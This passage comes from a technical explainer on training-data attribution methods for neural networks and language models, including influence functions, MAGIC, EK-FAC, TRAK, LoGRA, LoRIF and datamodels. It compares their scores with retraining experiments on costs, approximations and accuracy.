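Even an exact derivative describes the output only near $w = 1$, and removal takes the weight all the way to 0. The prediction is right if the output changes along a nearly straight line between the two. In the two-step run with the values 9 and 3 it does, because the run visits the 9 only once and the loss is quadratic. A second pass through the same two values ends at

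$$\theta = 2.25 + 3w - 0.5625\,w^2.$$

The squared term appears because the second visit acts on a parameter that the first visit has already moved. The derivative at $w = 1$ predicts that removing the 9 lowers the parameter by 1.88, but retraining lowers it by 2.44.

Ilyas and Engstrom call a training procedure smooth if small changes in the example weights change the derivative only slightly, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and they expect any method that adds up the effects of single examples to fail on those. One can often find a smooth variant. For the language models, they added a small constant under the square root in the optimiser Adam, which keeps the derivative from becoming extremely large. A simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the initial model weights, but the derivative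 then ignores the effect of the data during those steps. MAGIC's high scores therefore hold for training procedures chosen or adjusted to suit it.

The fall from 0.91 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 is a test of linearity, since the derivative stays the same while the number of removed images grows from 500 to 2,500. The fine-tuned story model shows no such fall, so its output must be close to linear over the whole range. Removing one example is a much smaller change than removing 1% of the data, which is encouraging for leave-one-out predictions. However, a few examples with strongly nonlinear effects could go unnoticed in a random set of 500.

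Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the effect of single examples by leaving one out of one training step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. They then ranked the examples by the resulting change in loss. They trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's update using running averages of past gradients. Earlier methods differentiated plain gradient descent even when the model had been trained with AdamW, so Deng and colleagues derived a recursion for AdamW itself. The table gives the rank correlations between the estimated and true changes at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

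| Model | Learning rate | AdamW recursion | Plain gradient descent recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
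| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every setting, but the learning rate often mattered as much. A higher rate makes each step larger, which increases the error of the linear approximation, and this error accumulates over later steps. For examples near the end of a run, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested on the digits. Most of the remaining error on the simple network came from predicting how the weights would move, and little came from linearising the query's loss. Some of it may be unrelated to linearity, because the method Deng and colleagues build on replaces each Hessian with a matrix made from gradients, which takes less compute.

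They also derived an error estimate that requires no retraining. It grows with the square of the propagated response, as a second-order term should, and its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 on the digits. A developer could use it to identify the examples with the least reliable scores.

### Runs too unstable to differentiate

The factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ shrinks the response in directions with moderate positive curvature but enlarges it in directions with negative curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.05, the response grows by 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of about $10^{65}$ over 30,000 steps.

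Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found growth of this kind when they applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter language model trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step going back through 30,518 training steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative during the backward pass kept all scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, neither distinguishable from zero with 12 retrained subsets each. The main obstacle, more than numerical precision, is that such a large derivative can describe only an extremely small change in an example's weight, because the model's loss cannot actually change by the amount the derivative predicts for a larger one.

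Short stretches of the same kind of training were much more predictable. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained it for 100 more steps, and attributed only those steps. The median LDS over queries was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. On the same retrained models, the product of the two gradients at a single checkpoint scored near zero. For the smaller model, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.99 in short windows to −0.08 in a 400-step window. Longer windows also had smaller batches, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop.

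High scores within a window did not carry over to other runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers, and rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. The ranking of individual blocks could predict the effect of removing data from the run it came from, but it was almost useless for predicting the effect in another run. Only patterns across whole types of data recurred. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

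## The cost of retraining and of exact influence

For a training set of 50,000 examples and a network with 10 million parameters, measuring the effect of every example by retraining takes 50,000 runs per seed. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained the image classifier ResNet-9 on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in 17 seconds on one A100 GPU. A run on the full data would take about twice as long, so 50,000 runs would take about 20 days on one GPU. That is feasible, but one seed is far too few. At the 86,000 runs per arm estimated earlier for CIFAR-10, the total is 4.3 billion runs, or about 4,600 years on one GPU.

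Computing exact influence requires no retraining, but it does require a Hessian with one row and one column per parameter. For 10 million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries, which at four bytes each take up 400 terabytes, the memory of about 2,600 H200 GPUs. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, with $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, forming the matrix takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$. With 50,000 examples and 10 million parameters, that is $5\times10^{18}$ operations to form it and $10^{21}$ to invert it.

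In a fully connected network, one gradient takes about six operations per parameter. Twenty passes through the data then take $6\times10^{13}$ operations, and 50,000 retrainings take $3\times10^{18}$. Inverting the Hessian therefore costs over 300 times as much as retraining once without each example. The derivative is the cheaper option only because nobody has to compute the inverse itself. For a query $q$, it is enough to solve one linear system,

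$$(G+\lambda I)\,v = \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^s),$$

and take the product of $v$ with each training gradient. The products require a gradient for every training example, which costs about as much as one pass of training.

### Sharing retrained models among examples

Estimating influence by retraining takes much less compute if every trained model provides evidence about every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated how much each training image changes the probability that a network classifies a given image correctly. Doing this directly with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 runs per example, or 5 million runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the accuracy of the networks trained with it to the accuracy of those trained without it.

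If $t$ is the number of networks and $r$ is the smaller of the shares with and without the example, their bound on the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{rt}+\frac{1}{(1-r)t}+\frac{e^{-rt/16}}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and the 4,000 networks trained for CIFAR-100, the square root of this bound is 0.035. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples. Estimating each example's influence separately to the same precision would take about 42 million training runs.

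The networks being compared also differ in the rest of their training data, which adds a little noise. On CIFAR-10, the noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 reported earlier implies that differences between random halves add 29% to the variance between seeds. If the effects of single examples are additive, about 220,000 networks trained on random halves would match the precision of the 4.3 billion direct runs. Training them at 17 seconds each would take one GPU about 43 days.

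Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 such networks and fitted a linear model, which they call a datamodel, to the results. For each query, it predicts the network's output from a list of which training examples were in the subset:

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i.$$

The output here is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The weight $\theta_i$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with margins averaged over 100 networks.

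Fitting the weights by ordinary least squares gives the same answer as Feldman and Zhang's comparison, up to a constant factor, as the number of subsets goes to infinity, if each is a random half of the training data. Ilyas and colleagues added a penalty on the weights' absolute values, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. With the penalty, 10,000 networks gave better predictions than 300,000 did without it. The penalty saves much computation, but it can erase the small effects that most single examples have.

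### Effects in a smaller training set

Both methods estimate an average effect in training sets smaller than the full one. Let $f(I)$ be the average output after training on a set $I$. The target for an example $z$ is

$$\mathbb E_I\big[f(I\cup\{z\}) - f(I)\big],$$

where $I$ is a random set of $m-1$ other examples. The sensitivity curve at the full data set concerns only the largest such set, with $m=n$.

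Part of the difference comes from sample size. Adding a value to $m-1$ others moves their mean by an amount proportional to $1/m$, so the effect in a random half is about twice the effect in the full data. Multiplying each effect by its sample size removes this part of the difference if the sensitivity curve has already converged at the smaller size.

Rescaling does not help when the examples depend on one another. Suppose a network classifies a query correctly if its training set contains at least one of three interchangeable images. With the full data, removing any one of them changes nothing. In a random half of the data, one of the images matters when the other two are missing, which happens a quarter of the time. If the network instead needs two particular images together, removing either one from the full data matters, but in a random half, one has no effect when the other is absent.

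| Share of the data in each subset | Effect of one of three interchangeable images | Effect of one of two images needed together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Ilyas and colleagues saw signs of this in their image data. For one query, a datamodel fitted to 10% subsets found near-duplicates that the one fitted to random halves missed, and for others the reverse happened. They suggest that small subsets are better for finding the effects of large groups of similar examples, and large subsets for effects that depend on a few examples.

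Larger subsets bring the target closer to the full-data effect, but they leave fewer networks trained without a given example. With 99% subsets, only about 40 of 4,000 networks lack it, and the root of Feldman and Zhang's bound rises to about 0.26. They chose 70% as a compromise. They also relate the estimate from random halves to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each participant's contribution. But a uniformly random subset gives a related measure, the Banzhaf value, because the Shapley value gives equal total weight to every subset size. Each of the three interchangeable images has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

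Although datamodels have a different target, they can predict the effects of some changes to the full data set. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images from CIFAR-10, retrained, and found a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual changes in the margin. However, they chose many of these groups for their large predicted effects, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of removing one ordinary image.

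### Solving the linear system without storing the matrix

Iterative solvers never form the curvature matrix. They need only its product with a vector, which costs at least as much as a gradient on the same batch, and enough memory for a few lists of $p$ numbers, 40 megabytes each in the running example. Koh and Liang used a solver called LiSSA, which starts from a guess $v_0$ and repeats

$$v_{k+1} = v_k - \alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)\,v_k - \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^s)\big],$$

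estimating $G$ from a new random batch at each step. With enough steps and averaging over the random batches, the result approaches the exact solution.

The main difficulty is the number of steps the solver needs. The step size $\alpha$ must stay below 1 divided by the sum of the largest curvature and the damping. If the largest curvature is 100 and the damping is 0.01, $\alpha$ is about 0.01. In a flat direction, each step removes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining error, so reducing the error by 99% takes about 46,000 steps. According to Wang and colleagues, stopping after $J$ steps acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. After 1,000 steps, this extra damping is 0.1, ten times the damping the user chose. The solver must also start again for each query.

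EK-FAC replaces the iterations with an approximate matrix that is easy to invert. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $s$ at its outputs. The layer's block of the Gauss–Newton matrix is therefore an average of Kronecker products, which multiply every entry of one matrix by every entry of another. The approximation averages the two factors separately:

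$$\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[ss^\top\big].$$

Suppose the 10 million parameters form ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The exact block for one layer has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up 4 terabytes. K-FAC stores only the two factors, which have a million entries each and take up 8 megabytes in total. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the eigenvalues from the actual gradients, which takes another pass through the data. Sindlinger and colleagues left this step out because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve attribution.

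EK-FAC ignores all curvature between layers and any dependence between a layer's inputs and its output gradients. In convolutional layers, it also assumes that derivatives at different image positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics everywhere in the image. More computation does not correct these errors. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that for large models EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's, but their analysis assumes that EK-FAC has the correct eigenvectors, which these simplifications do not guarantee.

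Wang and colleagues combined EK-FAC and LiSSA in a solver called ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, which speeds up progress in flat directions. In their experiments, 200 to 300 further iterations were enough, compared with the thousands that LiSSA can need.

The largest improvement in attribution, the rise in LDS from 0.25 to 0.6 mentioned earlier, was for a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-9 is a convolutional network, so EK-FAC makes its additional assumptions there. Attribution accuracy also improved in almost all the other settings, but on FashionMNIST most of the benefit appeared only after Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of several trained networks. They suggest that the main source of error is the linear system in some settings and the assumptions behind the formula in others.

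### Projecting and compressing the gradients

Storing the training gradients avoids recomputing them for every query, but in the running example they would fill 2 terabytes. *TRAK* (2023) shortens each gradient to $k$ numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, a technique called random projection. With $k = 4{,}096$, the stored gradients take up 0.8 gigabytes and the curvature matrix 67 megabytes.

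*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes out the resulting score. If $\phi(q)$ is the projected query gradient and the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected training gradients, the scores of all training examples are

$$\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q,$$

where the diagonal matrix $Q$ gives more weight to examples whose labels the model predicts less confidently. Besides the leverage correction, TRAK drops the weights that describe how sharply each example's loss curves, because its developers found that they made no difference to predictions.

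Random projection preserves the angle between two gradients only approximately. The error in their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.016 for $k = 4{,}096$, so a true cosine of 0.01 is smaller than the typical error. Tong and colleagues show that projection can add significant error and that with too few dimensions TRAK may fail to identify influential examples. Too many dimensions can also hurt. Wang and colleagues tried values of $k$ between 128 and 20,480 on their 3,072 images, and 512 worked best. This is probably because $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has no inverse once $k$ exceeds the number of examples, and inverting it greatly magnifies small errors well before that point.

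Storing the random matrix would also take 164 gigabytes for 10 million parameters and $k=4{,}096$. LoGRA, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by treating each layer's gradient as a matrix and projecting its rows and columns separately. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, two random matrices of 64,000 entries each reduce the gradient to 64 by 64, or 4,096 numbers. LoGRA stores these numbers for every layer and example, and inverts a separate curvature matrix for each layer.

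Better scores need larger projections, which increase memory use and running time again. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LoRIF* that reducing both dimensions of a large GPT2-small layer by a factor of four leaves about 147,000 numbers per gradient. The curvature matrix for that one layer then takes more than 80 gigabytes. In their test, reading the stored gradients from disk took 96% of LoGRA's time per query batch.

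LoRIF compresses both the gradients and the curvature. It approximates each projected gradient matrix by a product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, a 192 by 768 gradient takes 960 numbers to store instead of 147,456. For the curvature, LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most and treats the curvature in all others as zero, so damping alone determines their weight.

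On GPT2-small, compressing a gradient to a rank-1 approximation preserves only 30% to 38% of its squared length. Storing these approximations instead of the full projected gradients cut storage from 2,298 to 17 GiB but lowered the LDS from 0.35 to 0.21. The next table gives results for 232,585 training sequences and a batch of 487 queries.

| Method on GPT2-small | LDS | Storage | Time per batch | Preparation |
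|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 7 hours |
| LoGRA, larger projection | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 s | 37 min |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 6 hours |
| LoGRA, smaller projection | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 56 s | 19 min |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 s | 48 min |

EK-FAC scored highest but recomputed every training gradient for the batch. LoRIF's advantage is clearest at rank 1, where its score nearly matched the smaller LoGRA's with about a ninth of the storage. At rank 32 it scored higher than the larger LoGRA, but preparation and queries both took longer.

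Repeatedly retraining Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, was not feasible, so Li, Le and colleagues took one gradient step on the highest-scoring training examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. This increase is called the tail-patch score. The researchers scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for batches of 1,000 queries.

| Method on Apertus-70B | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time per batch | Preparation |
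|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 180 hours |
| LoRIF, smaller projection | 0.26% | 334 GiB | 223 s | 186 hours |
| LoRIF, larger projection | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 200 hours |

Preparation time is almost entirely spent computing one gradient per training example, which no form of compression avoids. The smaller LoRIF makes up for its longer preparation after 25 batches, and the larger one after 295. Computing MAGIC's exact derivative takes the equivalent of three to five training runs for every query. The tail-patch score, however, measures only whether another training step on the top examples helps the query, not what would happen if they had been left out of training.

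### Errors that more computation removes

More iterations reduce a solver's error, and larger projections and higher ranks usually reduce the error from compression. With unlimited computation, the iterative solvers LiSSA and ASTRA could get arbitrarily close to the damped influence score. EK-FAC, LoGRA and LoRIF would still have some error because they leave out the curvature between layers, as would TRAK because of the weights it drops. Even an exact solver only computes the damped score, which can differ from the effect of retraining. In the earlier regression that fits both training examples exactly, it returns zero for an example whose deletion changes the prediction.

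In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same trained networks and the same damping, so the rise on ResNet-9 came from solving the system more accurately. Inaccurate solutions probably also made influence functions look worse than they are in some earlier tests. In several published comparisons, scores from LiSSA did worse than the plain product of gradients.

Other factors explain the remaining gap between 0.6 and 1. Each retrained output was an average over 50 seeds, so noise in the test probably explains little of it. Damping, unfinished training and the presence of several minima all remain as sources of error, and the test removes half the data at once, a far larger change than a derivative describes. Averaging scores over several trained networks reduces the dependence on one minimum, but that computation goes into training more networks rather than solving the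 linear system.

A developer can tell the two kinds of error apart by running an iterative solver until the scores stop changing. If those scores still differ from the retraining results, a better solver will not help.

### Cosine similarity instead of influence

Some methods change the score on purpose. Sindlinger and colleagues normalise it to prevent training examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the results. If $u = H^{-1/2}\nabla_\theta L(q)$ and $v = H^{-1/2}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ are the two gradients after each has received half of the curvature correction, the influence score is $u^\top v$. The normalised score is their cosine similarity,

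$$\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by $\lVert u\rVert$ does not affect the ranking for a given query, because $u$ is the same for every training example. Dividing by $\lVert v\rVert$ does affect it.

In the sample 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 with the query 8, the values 6 and 9 have influence scores of 3 and 12. Removing 6 raises the query's loss by 0.78, and removing 9 raises it by 3.5. With only one parameter, two gradients must point in the same or opposite directions. The gradients for 6 and 9 both point in the same direction as the query's, so each value has a cosine of exactly 1. The cosine correctly identifies both values as helpful but doesn't show that 9 matters more than four times as much as 6.

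With more parameters, normalising can also reverse a ranking. For $u = (1, 0)$, an example with $v = (6, 8)$ has an influence score of 6 and a cosine of 0.6, while one with $v = (0.9, 0.1)$ has a score of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.99. The influence formula predicts an effect over six times as large for the first example, but the cosine ranks the second higher.

An influence score divided by $n$ is a predicted change in loss, so one can add up these predictions over a group and check the total by retraining. Cosines are not in units of loss, and their sum does not estimate the effect of removing a group. On GPT2-small, TrackStar, which normalises its scores, reached an LDS of 0.26, compared with 0.31 for LoGRA with the same storage, though the two also differ in how they approximate curvature. A developer looking for training documents that resemble a query may still prefer the cosine, because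 without normalisation a few documents with huge gradients would appear near the top for many unrelated queries. A company that wants to pay contributors in proportion to their effect on a model needs the gradient lengths that normalisation removes.

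## How well influence scores match retraining in deep networks

The direct way to check an influence score is to remove a training example, retrain the model and measure how the query's loss changes. Koh and Liang did this in 2017, starting with a model that satisfies their assumptions. They trained a lightly regularized logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they removed each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects in turn and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. This is unsurprising because the loss is smooth and convex and the average leverage cannot exceed 7,840/55,000, or about 0.14.

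Their test of a neural network violated more of the conditions. They trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the digits for 500,000 steps. The network had not converged, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 most influential images and trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing weights. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

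Several features of this test favoured the formula. The network had fewer than half as many parameters as training images, and its tanh activations are smooth. Each retraining started from the trained weights, so the network had little chance to reach a different minimum. The choice of images also helped, because if the 100 most influential images included both helpful and harmful ones, a method that got only the signs right would already have a high correlation.

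Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, which uses a loss with a kink. This hinge loss is zero for examples the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin and rises linearly for the others. When they set the second derivative at the kink to zero, the influence formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. They then kept the trained weights but computed the scores from a slightly rounded version of the loss. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation with retraining on the original loss was 0.95, and it was still 0.91 with a hundred times as much rounding. The rounded loss helps because its second derivative depends on how close each example is to the kink.

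In another experiment, they altered training images instead of removing them. They trained only the top layer of a pretrained network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 images. By changing a single training image in ways that people cannot see, they reversed the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. They retrained after every small change, for up to 100 rounds, so each derivative only had to be accurate over a short distance. Removing an image is one large step, so the derivative has to be accurate over a longer distance.

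### The fragility finding

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), by Basu, Pope and Feizi, extended the comparison to larger networks, using data sets that range from Iris, with 150 flowers, to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, including the small one from Koh and Liang, but often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. On ImageNet they were highly imprecise. Accuracy also depended strongly on the test example, the random approximation in the solver and the weight decay. The role of weight decay agrees with the theory for convex models, where a stronger penalty on the weights lowers every training example's leverage.

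A low correlation can mean that the formula is wrong, or that the retrained model does not show the effect of removing the example. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) attributes low correlations to the retraining. Earlier tests had followed Koh and Liang's procedure of removing an example and continuing to train the existing network. The paper examines apparent failures, including networks of different depths and widths trained on the Iris data, and concludes that this procedure is not valid for most applications of deep learning.

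A change in loss from the extra training cancels in the correlation if it is the same for every retrained network, but not if it depends on the batch order. Suppose that removing an example typically changes the query's loss by 0.001, while the extra training adds a change that varies by 0.01 from run to run. Even a perfect prediction of the removal effects would then have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the measured changes in loss.

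*Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) describes influence functions as often unreliable in deep non-convex models, but adds that some reported failures can depend on the evaluation protocol. In tests by Bae and colleagues, the scores agreed poorly with both continued training and retraining from the original initial weights, though noise may have contributed to the second result.

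### Fifty removals from GPT2-small

Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, ran a leave-one-out experiment that avoids continued training and averages over many seeds. They trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, for three epochs on 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia text. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 of the sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. The queries were 487 sequences from the validation set.

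Within each seed, all 51 runs had the same initial weights and batches. Removing a sequence left its batch with seven instead of eight, so every later sequence stayed in its original batch. Li and colleagues also turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, and used deterministic GPU algorithms.

Li and colleagues averaged each removal effect over the 50 seeds, and each influence score over the 50 models trained on all the sequences. For every query, they compared the ranking of the 50 sequences by score with their ranking by removal effect. The mean rank correlation was 0.365 for LoGRA and 0.397 for LoRIF. If scores and effects are roughly jointly normal, a correlation of 0.397 means that about 64% of pairs are ordered correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Because they chose the sequences at random, this result applies to ordinary training examples, whereas Koh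 and Liang's correlation was for the most influential images.

The 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.012 to either side, but they account only for variation from the choice of queries. All 487 queries share the same 50 removed sequences. For a single query, a rank correlation over 50 sequences has a standard error of about 0.14, and averaging over queries reduces this error only to the extent that the queries' errors are independent. Another random choice of sequences could therefore change the mean correlation by much more than 0.012. Even if all the queries shared the same error, LoRIF's correlation would be nearly three standard errors above zero.

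The paper does not state whether the shared initial weights were random or pretrained. It describes training GPT2-small from scratch for the subset retraining behind its LDS results, but the settings of the leave-one-out experiment suggest pretrained weights. Each leave-one-out run took 384 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003. AdamW, the optimiser in the paper's group removals, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, or about 0.012 over the whole run. GPT-2's random initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, so a model trained from them would probably have learned little. If the runs did start from pretrained weights, the result may not carry over to training from scratch, which is usually less stable.

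Li and colleagues also do not report how reliable the averaged effects are, so their experiment cannot separate approximation error from noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in these averages that comes from differences between sequences rather than seed noise. By the attenuation formula, noise multiplies the correlation by approximately the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.9, a perfect method would reach 0.95, and correcting for noise raises LoRIF's correlation only to 0.42. If it is 0.16, a perfect method would reach only 0.40, and LoRIF's scores are almost perfect.

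Noise may well be part of the explanation, because even paired runs can diverge. The existing 2,550 runs would be enough to test this. One could average the effects separately over each half of the 50 seeds and correlate the two sets of averages. If that correlation were 0.6, for example, the reliability of the 50-seed averages would be 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75, and LoRIF's corrected correlation would be 0.46.

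Convergence would require the predicted changes to have the right size, but Li and colleagues report only rank correlations, which do not measure size.

### Removing whole groups

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used the full WikiText-103 training set of 232,585 blocks of text. For each of ten queries, they removed a group of either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked blocks and retrained with three seeds. They then measured the query's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The table shows the change in perplexity from a model trained on all the data.

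| Blocks removed | Top-ranked, LoRIF | Top-ranked, LoGRA | Bottom-ranked, LoRIF | Bottom-ranked, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Deleting 128 blocks, about 0.06% of the data, raised perplexity by about 0.9. Some of the changes in perplexity come from shorter training, because a model with less data takes fewer steps in three epochs. But removing the same number of top-ranked or bottom-ranked blocks shortens training equally, so the difference in perplexity between the two depends only on which blocks are missing. For LoRIF, that difference is 0.95 with 128 blocks removed and 17.4 with a quarter of the data removed. The scores identify helpful and harmful text, though the experiment covers only ten queries.

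The effect per block is largest at the top of the ranking. The first 128 blocks in LoRIF's ranking account for a rise of 0.0068 each, and the next 2,197 for 0.0009 each. Removing the top 128 blocks had indistinguishable effects under LoRIF and LoGRA, but removing the top 25% did slightly more damage under LoRIF. LoRIF's advantage in single removals therefore leads to only a small advantage when groups are removed.

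Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained a network on a fixed subset of their concrete-strength data and compared the distribution of its outputs with one predicted by unrolled differentiation. The predicted distribution was closer to the retrained models' outputs than the original models' outputs were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. This is a modest standard, since the prediction only has to be better than assuming no change.

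### Why group effects differ from sums

Adding up influence scores to predict a group's effect introduces an error that single removals do not have. In the earlier example, with values 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and query 8, removing the 9 raises the query's loss by 3.5 and removing the 6 raises it by 0.78, which add up to 4.28. Removing both lowers the mean to 3.33 and raises the loss by 6.39, but the influence formula predicts an increase of only 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. Of this 3.39 error, 1.28 comes from the formula's errors on single removals and 2.11 comes from adding up the effects of single removals.

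For least squares, there is an exact expression for the interaction. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the residuals of two examples, $h_1$ and $h_2$ their leverages, and $h_{12} = x_1^\top A^{-1}x_2$, where $A$ is the Hessian of the total loss. Removing both examples moves the parameters by $-A^{-1}(x_1e_1 + x_2e_2)$, where

$$e_1 = \frac{(1-h_2)\,r_1 + h_{12}\,r_2}{(1-h_1)(1-h_2) - h_{12}^2}$$

and $e_2$ is the same with the indices exchanged. Here $e_1$ is the error that a model trained without either example would make on the first one. If $h_{12}$ is zero, $e_1$ reduces to $r_1/(1-h_1)$, and the two removals move the parameters independently. If $h_{12}$ is positive and the residuals have the same sign, each example has been partly standing in for the other, and removing both has more effect than the two separate removals together. In the example, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_{12}$ are all 1/5, which gives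 errors of 5.67 for the 9 and 2.67 for the 6. These are their distances from the new mean of 3.33.

The changes in loss may not add up even when the parameter movements add up exactly, because the query's loss is curved. Both kinds of interaction occur between pairs of examples, and a group of $k$ examples has about $k^2/2$ pairs. Each pair typically contributes an interaction of order $1/n^2$, while the effect of a single example is of order $1/n$. The interactions are therefore small relative to the sum of single effects when $k/n$ is small, unless the examples resemble one another. The top-ranked texts for a query probably resemble one another, because they tend to share the query's subject or wording. The sum of scores is therefore likely to be least accurate for the groups that an attribution method selects.

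The leave-one-out effect can miss the influence of a group of similar examples. Exact copies are the extreme case, because the remaining copies can make up for the loss of one. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the first copy of each sentence in their text collection, which reduced it from 341 million sentences to 163 million. Without that step, many sentences would have had almost no leave-one-out effect, however much the model depended on their content. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the tendency to miss group effects as one reason to question the leave-one-out effect as a target for attribution.

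### Recovering known grammar and facts

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test based on content they knew was in the training data. They chose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts and filtered out the sentences that contained it. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full text and another on the filtered text. Their queries were limited to cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then checked how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern or fact.

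The training sets had between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and the methods ranked sentences within samples of about 5 million. Each query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The methods ranked each training sentence by the difference between its scores for the two query sentences.

The table gives results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question. The wh-island pattern separates "Which girls ran?" from "Which ran girls?", and the quantifier pattern allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". GradSim compares gradients without curvature correction.

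| Pattern | Only full model correct | Only filtered model correct | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 1 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 1 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 49 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 103 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for every grammatical pattern. TrackStar was the best for facts, but at most 35% of its top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did.

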